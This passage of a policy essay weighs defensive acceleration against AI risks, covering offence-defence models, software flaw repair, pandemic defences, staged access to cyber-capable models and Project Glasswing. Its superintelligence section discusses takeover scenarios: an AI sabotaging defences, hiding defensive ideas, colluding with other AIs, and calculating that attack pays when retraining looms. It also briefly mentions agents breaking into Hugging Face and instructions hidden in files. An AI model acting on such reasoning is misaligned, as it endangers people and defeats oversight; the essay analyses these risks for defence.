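Clancy turns this argument into a small model. Large organisations have a stock of technologies, *A*, that grows by a fraction *g* each year. Small organisations get each technology *T* years later. A share *s* of all technologies is safe and a share *o* is offensive. Large organisations defend, and only small ones attack. AI may also give small organisations early access to a fraction *x* of the technologies they are waiting for.

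The ratio of safe to offensive technologies follows in four steps:

1. Without AI, small organisations have what large ones had *T* years ago, which is A/(1+g)ᵀ.
2. They lack the rest, A − A/(1+g)ᵀ, and AI gives them a fraction *x* of it.
3. Their total is therefore A × ((1−x)/(1+g)ᵀ + x).
4. Defenders have *s* × A safe technologies, and attackers have *o* times the total in step 3. Dividing one by the other removes A:

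s / (o × ((1−x)/(1+g)ᵀ + x))

In Clancy's appendix, this formula ends in "+ 1", but his definitions give "+ x". The "+ 1" looks like a misprint, because it contradicts s(1+g)ᵀ/o, his result for the case where AI gives no early access.

Suppose, for illustration, that safe and offensive technologies are equally common and the lag is 20 years.

| Early access through AI | Technology grows 2% a year | Technology grows 4% a year |
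|---|---|---|
| None | 1.49 | 2.19 |
| Half of what small groups lack | 1.20 | 1.37 |
| Everything they lack | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Faster growth helps defenders because attackers who are the same number of years behind then lack a larger share of the available technologies. At 2% growth, an organisation 20 years behind has about two-thirds of them, and at 4% it has less than half. Early access through AI removes much of this advantage. If it gives attackers half of the technologies they lack, defenders will always have less than twice as many as attackers, however fast science advances.

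The result depends heavily on the assumption that only small organisations attack. A government with a secret biological weapons programme may have the same tools as the governments it threatens, in which case the lag offers no protection. Buterin's main worry about superintelligence is militaries, which are among the largest organisations.

The model also holds the lag constant however fast science moves. Clancy quotes the mathematician John von Neumann, who wrote in 1955 that efforts to keep military science separate from the rest succeed for perhaps five years. If AI doubled growth from 2% to 4% but cut the lag from 20 years to five, the ratio would fall from 1.49 to 1.22. Growth would have to exceed 8% a year to bring the ratio back to 1.49.

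The ratio of safe to offensive technologies can also improve while the danger grows. With no early access, small groups would have 47% more offensive technologies after 40 years of 4% growth than after 40 years of 2% growth. Defenders would have gained even more safe technologies, but one of the new weapons could still be dangerous if none of those technologies worked against it.

Clancy was surprised that the effect made little difference to his main results. Using the past effect of science on life expectancy, he estimates that an extra year's worth of progress would lower the yearly risk from engineered pandemics by about 0.26% of its previous level, so a 2% risk would become about 1.995%. The same progress would also bring the danger forward by a year. To reduce the overall risk of extinction, it would have to lower the yearly risk by about 2% of its previous level, nearly eight times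 as much. His model is a reason to doubt that faster science always favours attackers, but it is a weak argument for speeding up science as a whole.

### A defence against every weapon

Peter Barnett and Aaron Scher work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants governments to be able to halt dangerous AI development. Their 2025 paper, *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, considers a world with light regulation that relies on defensive acceleration for safety. Barnett and Scher are pessimistic because defences would have to be good enough in every relevant domain, and they think biological weapons are much easier to build than to defend against. They also argue that threats of retaliation would not make up for inadequate defences, because powerful AI would eventually spread to terrorists, some of whom are willing to die.

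Defending adequately against every kind of weapon is hard even if each defence is likely to work. With five kinds of weapon and an independent 90% chance of an adequate defence against each, the chance of being safe from all five is 0.9⁵, or about 59%.

However, this calculation assumes that any one weapon is enough for a catastrophe. Some attacks have to get past several defences in a row. An AI might have to break into a laboratory's computers to make a pathogen, and the pathogen would then have to spread through buildings with clean air. If each defence independently has a 90% chance of stopping the attack, both fail only 1% of the time. Defenders therefore do much better when they can make attackers get past several defences than when attackers can choose the weakest target.

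Barnett and Scher accept that defensive acceleration could avoid some risks, and suggest that monitoring DNA synthesis could do so at little cost. Besides building defences, Buterin would accept liability and, if necessary, a pause in AI computing. Barnett and Scher disagree with him more about how much defences could achieve before powerful AI spreads. That depends on the domain, since defenders face quite different problems in software and biology.

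### Finding and repairing software flaws

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) explains that an AI system that quickly finds flaws in software could help attackers exploit them or defenders repair them first. In the final of a competition run by DARPA, the US military's research agency, one AI system found 77% of the flaws that the organisers had planted in real software, as well as some that nobody had planted. Google's AI agent Big Sleep discovered a critical flaw in a widely used database program.

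Attackers use these abilities too. In November 2025 an AI developer reported that an attacker had used its models to automate 80–90% of the work in an intrusion, with people stepping in only for critical decisions. Criminals can also buy ready-made AI tools that let them attack with less skill. The early access in Clancy's model has already begun in software.

When Bengio and colleagues published their assessment in February 2026, they knew of no real attack that general-purpose AI had carried out from start to finish. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face that summer, so defenders can no longer assume that a serious attack needs a person directing each stage.

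It is less clear how much additional harm AI has caused. The volume of data stolen using ten major families of ransomware, software that criminals use to extort money, rose by 92.7%. Bengio and colleagues think AI's contribution to this increase was probably limited and less important than other factors. Better detection could also explain some of the recorded rise in cyberattacks.

Finding a flaw protects users only once the developer has repaired it and they have installed the repair. Bengio and colleagues cite an industry warning that attackers are exploiting newly disclosed flaws more quickly, leaving defenders less time for both steps. Even if AI speeds up attackers and developers equally, users may be exposed for longer. In the following illustration, somebody discloses a flaw on day 0, and users take 30 days to install the repair once it is available.

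| | Before AI | Attackers and developers seven times faster |
|---|---|---|
| Developer releases the repair | Day 7 | Day 1 |
| Attackers have a working attack | Day 14 | Day 2 |
| Users install the repair | Day 37 | Day 31 |
| Time exposed to attack | 23 days | 29 days |

The exposure grows because nothing has sped up installation. If automatic updates cut the 30 days to three, users would be exposed for only two days. Better updating could therefore do more for safety than a better program for finding flaws, although some hospitals and power stations cannot restart their equipment whenever a new update appears.

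Defenders also need more reliable tools than attackers do. A criminal can try an AI tool that fails nine times out of ten, but a power company cannot let such a tool rewrite its control software. Bengio and colleagues point out that AI tools have no standard methods of quality assurance, which makes them harder to use in critical sectors. Attackers can also target defensive AI, for example by hiding instructions in a file it reads. Developers cannot stop their models from answering questions about hacking without hindering defenders, who ask many of the same questions.

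A well-funded company can still fix many flaws. Anthropic made 18,000 repairs to its own systems in 2026, though the number alone does not show how serious the problems were or how many remain. A small town's water company has fewer flaws to fix but may have nobody to fix them.

Buterin expects defenders to win in the end. In *My response to AI 2027* (2025), he argues that if everybody has AI that is excellent at finding flaws, developers will check their programs with it before release. Attackers using similar AI would then find nothing to exploit. This would remove the delay in installing fixes, at least for new software, because users would never receive the flawed version.

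He thinks flaws will remain where it is hard to specify what people want a program to do. They will also remain in unimportant software, because companies will use AI to write more code instead of making the same amount more secure. He doesn't think either problem should let an attacker take control of a machine that keeps people alive. He admits he is more optimistic than most experts in the field. Part of his evidence is a graph of falling error rates that he based on a survey by an AI research tool, which is weak support for such an important claim.

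The argument is stronger than the graph. A program contains a finite number of flaws, and each permanent repair leaves fewer for the next attacker. But companies keep writing new code, and much old equipment will never get an update. Attackers could do considerable damage before Buterin's secure software replaces what people use now, especially if they get a powerful new model before developers have checked their own programs with it.

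### Building defences before a pandemic

The human body can't be updated like software, so defenders in biology depend even more on what is already in place. Clancy cites a 2014 book by Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who argues that the difficulty of the laboratory work has been the main barrier for attackers seeking biological weapons, whereas the main barrier to nuclear terrorism was access to materials.

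AI could weaken this barrier by teaching people what to do. Soice and colleagues showed in 2023 how a chatbot could tutor someone developing a biological weapon. Critics replied that the study had not compared the chatbot with an ordinary search engine. Clancy adds that much laboratory skill is *tacit knowledge*, which people learn by practice and rarely write down, so a model trained on text might not be able to teach it.

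By 2025, several AI companies had added safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons, according to Bengio and colleagues. Such a result justifies caution, but it does not show that a novice with the model would succeed in a laboratory.

Forecasts give a rough idea of how the balance might change. Clancy used a forecasting tournament with about 170 participants, half *superforecasters*, people with a good record on short-term questions, and half experts in relevant subjects. He calculated the yearly chance that an engineered pathogen kills more than 1% of the world's population from their answers, excluding futures in which AI transforms society or something else causes extinction first.

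| | 2023–2030 | 2030–2050 | 2050–2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 0.04% | 0.06% | 0.05% |
| Experts | 0.18% | 0.41% | 0.13% |

Both groups expect the risk to rise and then fall, as it would if weapons came first and defences caught up later. But the forecasters did not say how much of the fall would come from better defences. The experts' figure for 2030–2050 is nearly seven times the superforecasters', even after long debate between the two groups, so the predicted rise and fall is more informative than any of the numbers.

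Scientists can respond quickly once a disease has their attention. About 5% of academic papers published after May 2020 concerned covid. Researchers also started more covid trials than their response to other diseases would have predicted, given the number of potential deaths. The US National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases received large funding increases during the AIDS epidemic and again when officials feared bioterrorism. Clancy concludes that the research system would also react strongly to engineered pandemics.

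These responses mostly came after a disease had begun to spread, and it is much harder to tell beforehand whether a country is ready. In 2019 a panel of experts rated countries' ability to prevent and handle epidemics. Robert Omberg and Alex Tabarrok later compared these ratings with what happened during covid and found that almost none of them predicted how well a country did. Countries whose governments were better at carrying out policies vaccinated people sooner, but Clancy warns that the results on deaths are not robust. A country could therefore spend heavily on preparedness and score well but still be badly protected.

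Buterin prefers protection that works without a good government response. In *My response to AI 2027*, he estimates that cleaner air could cut the spread of airborne diseases by a factor of 4, telling infected people immediately to stay at home by a factor of 3, and even simple ways of strengthening the immune system in the airways by a factor of 1.5. Multiplied together, these would cut the spread by a factor of 18, enough to stop even measles, for which scientists often give a reproduction number of 12 to 18.

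The estimate assumes that nearly everyone benefits from all three measures. The table shows what happens if each measure covers only half of the people or places that need it. If clean air covers only half, for example, spread falls to a quarter of its original level in that half and does not change in the other, so overall spread falls to 62.5% of its original level, a reduction by a factor of 1.6.

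| Measure | Factor with full coverage | Factor with half coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Cleaner air | 4 | 1.6 |
| Immediate warning and isolation | 3 | 1.5 |
| Stronger immune protection | 1.5 | 1.2 |
| All three | 18 | 2.9 |

At half coverage, the measures would not quite stop a disease with a reproduction number of 3, let alone measles. Buterin says his estimates are far from the best achievable, so better technology might partly make up for the missing coverage. Installing today's equipment in the remaining buildings would still help a great deal.

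Detection has a similar gap between what is possible and what is in use. PCR tests, such as those used for covid, detect only genetic sequences that scientists already know, so they cannot find a completely new virus. Buterin wants sensors that read unfamiliar sequences directly from the environment. They could detect a pathogen designed to spread for months before it makes anyone ill, but only if enough cities were using them before its release.

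### Defending against a superintelligence

A superintelligence could use all of these weapons, whereas a terrorist group might have one. Buterin responded in *d/acc* by proposing to prepare a defence for each of the main ways an AI might take over. Six months later, he tested this idea against *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others had published in April 2025.

In the scenario's worse ending, a superintelligence called Consensus-1 covers prairies and icecaps with factories and solar panels. In mid-2030 it decides that people are in the way. It releases a dozen biological weapons that infect almost everyone without symptoms, then sets them off with a chemical spray. Most people die within hours, and drones kill the survivors.

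Buterin objects that the scenario makes the leading AI extraordinarily powerful while everybody else's defences hardly improve, even though it also has cures for cancer and ageing by 2029. If the strongest AI can cover forests and fields with factories by 2030, he argues, the second-strongest should be able to fit buildings with sensors, lamps and filters. He would also expect people in such a world to have wearable devices that make and inject treatments against new infections. He admits that his defences would not cover every threat in the scenario, such as mosquito-sized killer drones, but he doubts that drones could win so suddenly.

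He lists three conditions for his defences to work:

1. Local authorities control physical security, and Consensus-1 does not control all of them.
2. Consensus-1 cannot immediately hack every country's defences.
3. It does not control information so completely that nobody wants to defend themselves.

Buterin thinks the first condition depends on whether governments all buy their security systems from one company or develop open ones locally, which they have yet to decide. The second depends on his optimism about software. For the third, he wants people to have AI on their own devices that is loyal to them and warns them about manipulation. An app in Taiwan already checks messages for scams and rumours on the user's phone. If there is too little time for everyone to get such tools, he would start with politicians, civil servants and programmers, whose decisions matter most in the scenario.

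He argues that his defences do not have to guarantee victory, because an AI that is already in a powerful position may decide not to attack if there is a high chance that the attack would at least partly fail.

The strength of this deterrent depends on what the AI has to lose. Suppose it values complete control at 100, its present position at 60 and defeat at zero. It would gain from attacking only if its chance of success were above 60%. But if it expected people to retrain or replace it soon, its present position might be worth only 20, and any chance above 20% would be enough. Discovering that an AI is dangerous could therefore weaken the deterrent when people most need it.

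Kokotajlo (2025) agrees in a detailed reply, *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, that a well-prepared rival with a trustworthy superintelligence could defeat any particular attack, including the biological one. But in the scenario's worse ending, nobody ever learns to make an AI loyal to anyone. The people who need Buterin's personal defenders could not build them, and the only AIs that could design the wearable devices would have a reason to sabotage those devices.

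Having several competing AIs would not necessarily help. In the comments on Kokotajlo's post, the researcher Abram Demski argues that companies train their AIs on similar data with similar methods, so the same failure could affect all of them. Lukas Finnveden adds that several hostile superintelligences could cooperate to overthrow humanity and divide the gains. Another commenter suggests that one of them might prefer to make a deal with humans against the others, but Thane Ruthenis replies that people could not enforce such a deal.

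Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, is more hopeful. He doubts that an AI could hold back defensive research without revealing itself. A company could ask its AI for the 50 most promising defensive projects and ask human experts for their own list. If the experts listed an excellent idea that the AI had left out, the company would have a reason to investigate and could train the AI not to hide such ideas. Davidson concedes that companies probably wouldn't make this much effort, and that it might not help much if they did.

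Kokotajlo thinks the warning would be too ambiguous. The AI could work on many impressive defences and neglect only those that would stop it. Some employees would be suspicious, but others would see an ordinary disagreement about priorities. He compares this to the public's relationship with OpenAI. He thinks many people don't want a company to gain so much unaccountable power but can't agree on what its failure to reform shows. He accepts Finnveden's point that things would be different if the whole company distrusted its AI and insisted on building defences.

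Kokotajlo and Davidson also disagree about how long a lead an attacker needs. Kokotajlo fears that trustworthy AIs six months behind a hostile one would lose, because the hostile one could think of something they had missed. Davidson considers a six-month gap acceptable because building the physical equipment for a takeover would take years. But installing air filters everywhere would also take years, so his argument works best if defenders start well before the danger appears.

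### When there is no second chance

Buterin's optimism about technology relies partly on problems that people fixed after they appeared, such as smog and the damage to the ozone layer. Nobody can fix a danger afterwards if it kills everyone the first time it strikes, so the defence has to work the first time, against an attack that its designers have never seen. Demski argues similarly that a superintelligence would probably choose a better method of attack than any that people had thought of, so showing that hacking, disease and persuasion might each fail does not show that people would survive.

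Eliezer Yudkowsky, who cofounded MIRI, doubts that people would build defences in time, even against dangers they can foresee. He was responding to the general hope that defensive AI will stay ahead of destructive AI, and had not yet read Buterin's essay. He asks why nobody built an AI to talk people out of chatbot-induced delusions before those delusions appeared. He adds that Covid did not even lead governments to stop research that makes viruses more dangerous, let alone invest massively in defences for the future.

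His examples are good evidence that people often prepare too late, but there are exceptions. Cryptographers are already replacing today's encryption to guard against quantum computers that cannot yet break it. They have a specific threat to work on and can test their replacements mathematically, two advantages that people building defences against a superintelligence lack.

One reply is that smaller disasters may come first. According to Clancy, the tournament's participants thought an engineered pandemic that humanity survives was much more likely than one that causes human extinction. The survivors could then prepare for something worse, just as the response to AIDS strengthened research on infectious diseases. This argument is reasonable when the threat comes from terrorists, who make mistakes and do not all act together. It is less reassuring about a superintelligence, which would have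 a strong reason to behave well until it was confident of winning.

Everyday use can also test some defences in advance. Engineers can learn from filters used against colds and flu where air still carries disease between rooms, and ordinary criminals test banks' computer security every day. These tests cannot reproduce an attack by a superintelligence, but they can help defenders fix weaknesses that it would otherwise exploit.

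Even a strong defence may fail if an attacker can keep trying. Suppose that a defence stops 95% of attacks. The chance that at least one of ten attacks succeeds is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or 40%. But suppose that each failed attack also has a 50% chance of exposing the attacker, after which people prevent any more. The attacker's overall chance of success is then

0.05 / (1 − 0.95 × 0.5)

or about 9.5%, however many attempts it plans. Identifying the attacker after a failure can therefore help more than a modest improvement in the defence. It works only if people can still act on what they learn, which they could not do if the AI already controlled their governments and armed forces.

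Kokotajlo agrees with Buterin that it is better to "armor the sheep" than to hunt every wolf, but thinks hunting the wolves is sometimes the only option. Societies deal with murder by catching murderers because they cannot make everybody impossible to kill. With superintelligence, he thinks the most powerful AIs at any time have to be trustworthy, even if some weaker ones are not. Buterin worries that relying on a single trusted AI would leave no protection if it turned out to be hostile.

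Kokotajlo does not want one company to win the race either. He would prefer countries to govern AI development together, which he thinks could work even if attack generally beats defence. He concedes that a real conflict would probably be messier than the sudden defeat in *AI 2027*, but he still expects a hostile superintelligence to have the advantage if it had won the trust of its company and the US government.

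He challenged Buterin to write his own version of the scenario, showing who builds the defences, when, and why the hostile AIs cannot stop them. This would be a useful test, because Buterin's case rests much more on what defenders could build with advanced AI than on who would have a trustworthy AI in time. Buterin says his essay is speculative and that nobody should treat its arguments as near-certainties. He also expects superintelligence to be less dangerous if it arrives in ten years than in three, and less dangerous still in thirty. Kokotajlo agrees that a later arrival would leave more room to develop and deploy defences.

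## Who should have protective technology, and when

Deploying a defence also means deciding who gets it first. This is easy with air filters, because a criminal gains nothing from owning one. It is much harder with a program that finds flaws in software, because the same program that helps a bank repair its systems could help a thief rob the bank. Bostrom, Buterin and MacAskill disagree about whom to trust with such tools, largely because they fear different failures.

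### What each side fears

In a 2002 paper, Bostrom worried most about dangerous capabilities reaching many independent powers. He therefore wanted responsible countries to keep a technological lead over potential enemies, and he favoured surveillance because it would make regulations easier to enforce. He also recommended gradually moving towards an international security system that could prevent arms races, instead of relying on national strength forever.

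Very little information may be enough to spread a danger. *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (Nielsen, 2023) recounts how Ted Taylor, a leading American designer of nuclear weapons, told the writer John McPhee that one way to make a crude bomb was so simple that he did not want to describe it. After reading the interview, the physicist Peter Zimmerman worked out a design. The hint did not give anyone a bomb, because plutonium is hard to make and governments control it. A dangerous computer program needs no rare ingredient, so a published copy may be all an attacker needs.

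Buterin mainly fears that the people in charge of protection will abuse their position or make a mistake that nobody else can correct. In *d/acc*, he adds that the world is becoming less cooperative and many powerful actors now pursue their own interests more openly. A country that seems responsible today may not stay that way. He criticizes the AI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner's proposal that the United States should race to a decisive lead in AI and then essentially force China to limit its computing. Buterin thinks this could combine the dangers of a race with those of central control.

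MacAskill fears that a small lead in AI could become a decisive advantage, so he would give an international project a monopoly on the most dangerous AI training. In Forethought's note, he also wants outsiders to benefit. Companies might buy shares in the project, and rival countries would get AI that made them richer and their leaders wiser, so they would have more to lose by threatening the status quo. He does not explain how to stop the project's leaders from using their monopoly to dominate everyone else.

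Suppose 1,000 organisations have a dangerous tool and each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of misusing it in a given year. The chance that at least one misuses it is 1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰, or 9.5%. Misuse is less likely if a single authority has the tool and a 3% chance of misusing it, but nobody could restrain that authority. If the tool also helps people repair software, the other 999 organisations might be able to limit the damage from one misuse. If it makes pathogens, one misuse could kill millions of people whatever the other organisations do. Bostrom's fear of widespread access is therefore more persuasive in biology, and Buterin's fear of concentrated power is more persuasive in software.

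### Making powerful groups share

Buterin returned to the subject in his essay *Balance of power* (30 December 2025). He writes that people fear big government, big business and the mob, but also want the progress that powerful groups can produce. He worries that large organisations increasingly outgrow small ones. For example, if a company has twice its rival's resources and grows by 10% a year while the rival grows by 5%, it will have 3.2 times as much as the rival after ten years and eight times as much after thirty.

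Management difficulties used to hold large organisations back, and so did the spread of their knowledge as employees changed jobs and competitors copied their products. Buterin thinks automation is making large organisations easier to manage. Proprietary technology also slows the spread of knowledge, because customers can use a product without being able to study or change it.

Buterin wants governments to require more diffusion of technology. The European Union already makes manufacturers use a common charging port, which makes it harder to lock customers into one company's products. He also suggests taxing products according to how proprietary they are, with no tax for companies that share their technology. He accepts that spreading power could put dangerous tools in more hands, and he relies on d/acc to make such a world safer.

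Requiring a company to share its technology immediately works much better for a charging port than for an AI model that can break into hospital computer systems, because attackers would get the model at the same time as defenders. A government could instead require the company to share its security fixes and detection tools at once, and the model itself only after defenders had used it. That would still limit the company's power, because its exclusive control would end on a fixed date.

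### Surveillance with guarantees

Nielsen looks for central protection that would leave people at least as free as they are now. He calls it *provably beneficial surveillance*, a system that detects and stops catastrophic threats while giving very strong guarantees of privacy and other liberties. Some guarantees could be mathematical proofs, and others would be safeguards in the institutions that run the system.

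Nielsen observes that Apple knows far more about him than the Stasi, East Germany's secret police, knew about most citizens, yet Apple seems to have done much less harm. He does not recommend Apple as a model, but he wants to know why. Most surveillance systems have little outside oversight, rarely divide the work among groups with different motives, and often have no competitors. He finds this encouraging because it means there are obvious improvements that nobody has tried.

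He prefers this approach to work on *provably safe AI*, which he thinks helps only if good actors build the AI. Somebody with bad intentions could ignore the safe design, but surveillance might detect them. He also thinks surveillance is more naturally a monopoly than computing. Buterin would probably see that as the main reason to worry about surveillance.

A narrow system could satisfy both of them. For instance, a company that makes synthetic DNA could compare an encrypted order with an encrypted list of dangerous sequences and learn only whether they matched. If several independent bodies each held part of the key, none of them could read the orders alone. Somebody would still have to decide which sequences belonged on the list, but this would give them much less power than the ability to watch everyone.

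Watching everyone would also produce many false alarms. Suppose one person in a million, or 8,000 people worldwide, is planning a catastrophic attack. A system that detected 99% of them and wrongly flagged 0.1% of everyone else would flag 7,920 plotters and about 8 million innocent people. About one alert in a thousand would be correct, and investigating the rest would intrude on millions of people. For half of the alerts to be correct, the system could wrongly flag only about one person in a million. Nielsen accepts that his idea needs extensive work, and guarantees of privacy would be especially hard to keep if officials had to investigate this many alerts.

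### Giving defenders a head start

Two proposals from 2025 avoid choosing permanently between central control and open access. One is in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, by Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member. It centers on the *adaptation buffer*, the time between a capability's first appearance at a few leading companies and its becoming widely available. She argues that preventing the spread permanently would take increasingly intrusive controls as the necessary computing became cheaper. She would rather use the buffer to prepare for wider access.

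The length of the buffer depends on whom people are worried about. Suppose a model costs $300 million to train, and the cost of matching it falls to a third every year. A group with $10 million could afford to match it after

log(300/10) / log(3)

or about three years. A government with $100 million would need only one year. But if any company that catches up publishes an open-weight model, the buffer ends for everyone on the same day, because nobody else has to pay for training. The least cautious company among those near the frontier can therefore determine how long everyone has to prepare.

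Ee, Covino, Labrador and colleagues proposed *differential access* to AI with cyber capabilities in *Asymmetry by Design*, a report for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy. Developers would promote access to the least risky tools, manage access to riskier ones, and deny access to the most dangerous ones by default. Some defenders would still get the most dangerous tools, so that they could prepare for attackers who might soon have something similar.

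Adaptation buffers fit DTD well, since Bostrom wanted defences in use before many powers had the corresponding weapons. They also fit d/acc if companies and governments use the time to protect everyone and then give up control of the capability. Differential access fits d/acc when developers promote wide access. Its most restrictive form fits DTD and most def/acc programmes better, because it relies on a company to pick trustworthy defenders. Both proposals are about who can use a capability that already exists, while MacAskill's framework is mainly about which capabilities to build.

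### How Anthropic and OpenAI limited access

In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI tried staged access, giving defenders powerful cyber capabilities before everyone else. Anthropic announced on 7 April that it did not plan to make its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, generally available. Anthropic wrote in *Project Glasswing* (2026) that AI models could now find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people, and that these capabilities would soon spread to less careful developers.

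Eleven other organisations joined Anthropic as launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 others that build or maintain critical software also received access. Fortune (2026) reported that members could scan their own systems and open-source code, and that the companies would share what they learned with the wider industry. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in free use of the model and gave $4 million to open-source security organisations.

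The flaws that the model found included a 27-year-old one in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. The flaw let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it. Another flaw, 16 years old, was in FFmpeg, a widely used video-processing program. Automated tests had run the faulty line of code five million times without catching the problem. Developers had repaired both flaws by the time Anthropic announced them.

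Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing on 2 June (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). Many worked in power, water, healthcare and communications, which the original group had not covered well. Each had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before getting access. On 6 October the company opened a larger programme with three levels of access, through which qualifying security professionals could apply to use its most capable models with fewer restrictions on cyber work.

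OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 but restricted its advanced cyber functions instead of the whole model. The public version refuses advanced cyber requests. Axios reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* that only a small group of testers would get the full capabilities. OpenAI planned to widen access through a programme called Daybreak.

Letting anyone with an account use Astra, but blocking answers to some questions, is closer to MacAskill's aim of restricting as little as possible, because a doctor or an engineer can still use it for other work. It also gives attackers more chances to trick the model into answering a forbidden question. Withholding Mythos Preview avoided that risk but also kept the public from using it for anything unrelated to hacking. Under both approaches, someone could steal the model or an approved user could misuse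 it. The model itself could also cause harm, as OpenAI's agents did at Hugging Face.

### Who was left out

By June, about 200 organisations had joined Anthropic's project or been invited to join. The company thinks hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and software maintainers will probably need the most advanced tools. Even if the number is only 200,000, the project had reached about one in a thousand. The partners named in April were all American, though Anthropic later expanded the project abroad.

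People without access can still benefit. If the Linux Foundation's developers repair a flaw in Linux, everyone who installs the update is safer. Anthropic estimates that, for most of its new partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people, so it makes sense to give these organisations access first. Staged access suits shared software well because a small group can protect a very large number of users.

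The benefit does not extend to software that only one organisation uses. A hospital may have a booking system that a contractor wrote for it fifteen years ago. Apple and Microsoft have no reason to examine that system, but an attacker with a capable model might. The hospital needs either its own access to such a model or someone with access who will check the system for it.

Access through one company is also easy to cut off. Anthropic reported in 2026 that the US government had issued an export control directive to suspend all access to two later models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The programme continued, and by October Anthropic was offering Mythos 5.1 to approved professionals. But the interruption supports Buterin's concern about central control, because an electricity company outside the US could meet all of Anthropic's requirements and still lose a security tool if the US government ordered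 it.

Anthropic's position resembles Bostrom's from 2002. The company says the new cyber capabilities are another reason for the United States and its allies to keep a decisive lead in AI. But it also suggests that an independent body, with members from companies and governments, might eventually be better suited to this work. Such a body could publish its admission rules and hear appeals from organisations it refused. Buterin would probably still object if the body answered mainly to the governments that wanted the lead.

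### How long the head start lasts

Staged access gives defenders less of an advantage when attackers can download a similar model. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models were about four months behind the leading models overall. In July, the UK AI Security Institute put the lag on cyber tasks at four to seven months. By comparison, Nielsen thinks it might take a decade or more to copy ASML's chip-printing machines.

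If these lags apply to Mythos Preview, anyone could have downloaded a similar model sometime between 7 August and 7 November. The table below shows how much time this left each group, counting from the date Anthropic announced that group's access.

| Group | Access announced | Head start with a four-month lag | Head start with a seven-month lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 50 initial partners | 7 April | 4 months | 7 months |
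| About 150 further organisations | 2 June | 2 months | 5 months |
| Professionals in the expanded programme | 6 October | None | 1 month |

The figures are rough. Many of the first partners had used the model for several weeks before the announcement, so their head start was slightly longer. The professionals who joined in October could use newer models, which gave them a new head start over anyone relying on open-weight ones. An average lag also does not show when other models will match a particular one. In June, Anthropic expected that many other companies would have similar models within six to twelve months, and that some might release them without safeguards.

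When organisations are added gradually, those that join later lose some of the time that the restriction is meant to give them. Anthropic had reasons to be careful, because every new member could leak or misuse the capability. But with a four-month lag, a water company that joined in June had already lost half of its time to prepare.

Some defenders may have had no head start. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (2026), the security expert Bruce Schneier disputes that Mythos is better than other models at finding flaws, and writes that the press had repeated this claim uncritically. If he is right, attackers may already have had equally good tools in April, and withholding Mythos Preview would have given defenders little extra time. His post gives no supporting measurements. However, the benchmark comparison that Anthropic highlighted in April does not settle the dispute, because it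 was with Anthropic's own next-best model.

### Whether defenders repaired the flaws in time

Anthropic announced in *Project Glasswing: An initial update* (2026) that it and its partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws by 22 May, and that progress was now limited by how quickly people could verify, report and repair them. Anthropic's public count from the same day, quoted on the Openwall security mailing list (2026), showed that it had reported 1,596 flaws to 281 open-source projects and knew of repairs for 97 of those flaws, about 6%.

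The situation had improved little five months after the launch. VulnCheck, a company that tracks software flaws, calculated that developers had fixed 202 of the project's findings, or 0.8%. Going by its percentages, there were about 26,000 findings. Fewer than one in ten had reached the software's maintainers.

| Status after five months | Findings | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 202 | 0.8% |
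| Reported to the maintainer but not confirmed as fixed | 2,096 | 8% |
| Withdrawn | 245 | 0.9% |
| Listed but apparently not yet reported | 191 | 0.7% |

If the two counts cover the same kinds of flaws, developers repaired about 105 in the three and a half months after 22 May, or 30 a month. At that rate, they would need nearly six years to repair the 2,096 they had already received. Open-weight models lag the frontier by four to seven months.

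These figures probably understate what the project achieved. Developers may repair flaws without telling anyone, and they have good reason to start with the most dangerous ones. Many of the unverified findings could be false alarms or minor problems. The figures may also leave out repairs that companies such as Microsoft made to their private software, which could be a large part of the benefit.

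Outsiders can't easily tell how much these corrections matter. Schneier also finds something "fishy" about Anthropic's data and objects that the company asks people to trust it without releasing the details. Anthropic has a good reason to keep unrepaired flaws secret, since a description could help an attacker. It therefore published a *cryptographic hash* for many of the flaws, a short code calculated from the full description. Nobody can work out the description from the code, but once Anthropic publishes the description, anyone can recalculate the code and confirm that Anthropic wrote the description before publishing the hash. Until then, the hash doesn't show whether the flaw is real or serious, so a review of a random sample by an independent group with confidential access would be more informative.

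The main delay comes from people. Security researchers usually give developers 90 days to repair a flaw before publishing it. If defenders have four months, this leaves only about 30 days to find the flaw, check it and get users to install the repair. Many open-source projects depend on a few volunteers, who may suddenly have to read and test dozens of reports. Finding flaws faster does not give these volunteers more time, and a long list of unrepaired flaws is valuable to anyone who steals it.

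In April, Anthropic offered up to 25 times as much in free use of Mythos Preview as it gave to open-source security organisations. Some of that free use can also help with fixing flaws, because partners now use the model to write fixes. In June, Anthropic said it would gradually shift its support from finding flaws to reporting them, fixing them and getting the fixes to users.

That change matters more than having another group of companies scan the same code. An attacker whose open-weight model rediscovered only a tenth of the 2,096 reported flaws would have about 210 possible ways in. To make better use of the next head start, a government could pay experienced programmers to join the most important open-source projects before the model is ready, so that they have time to learn how the software works.
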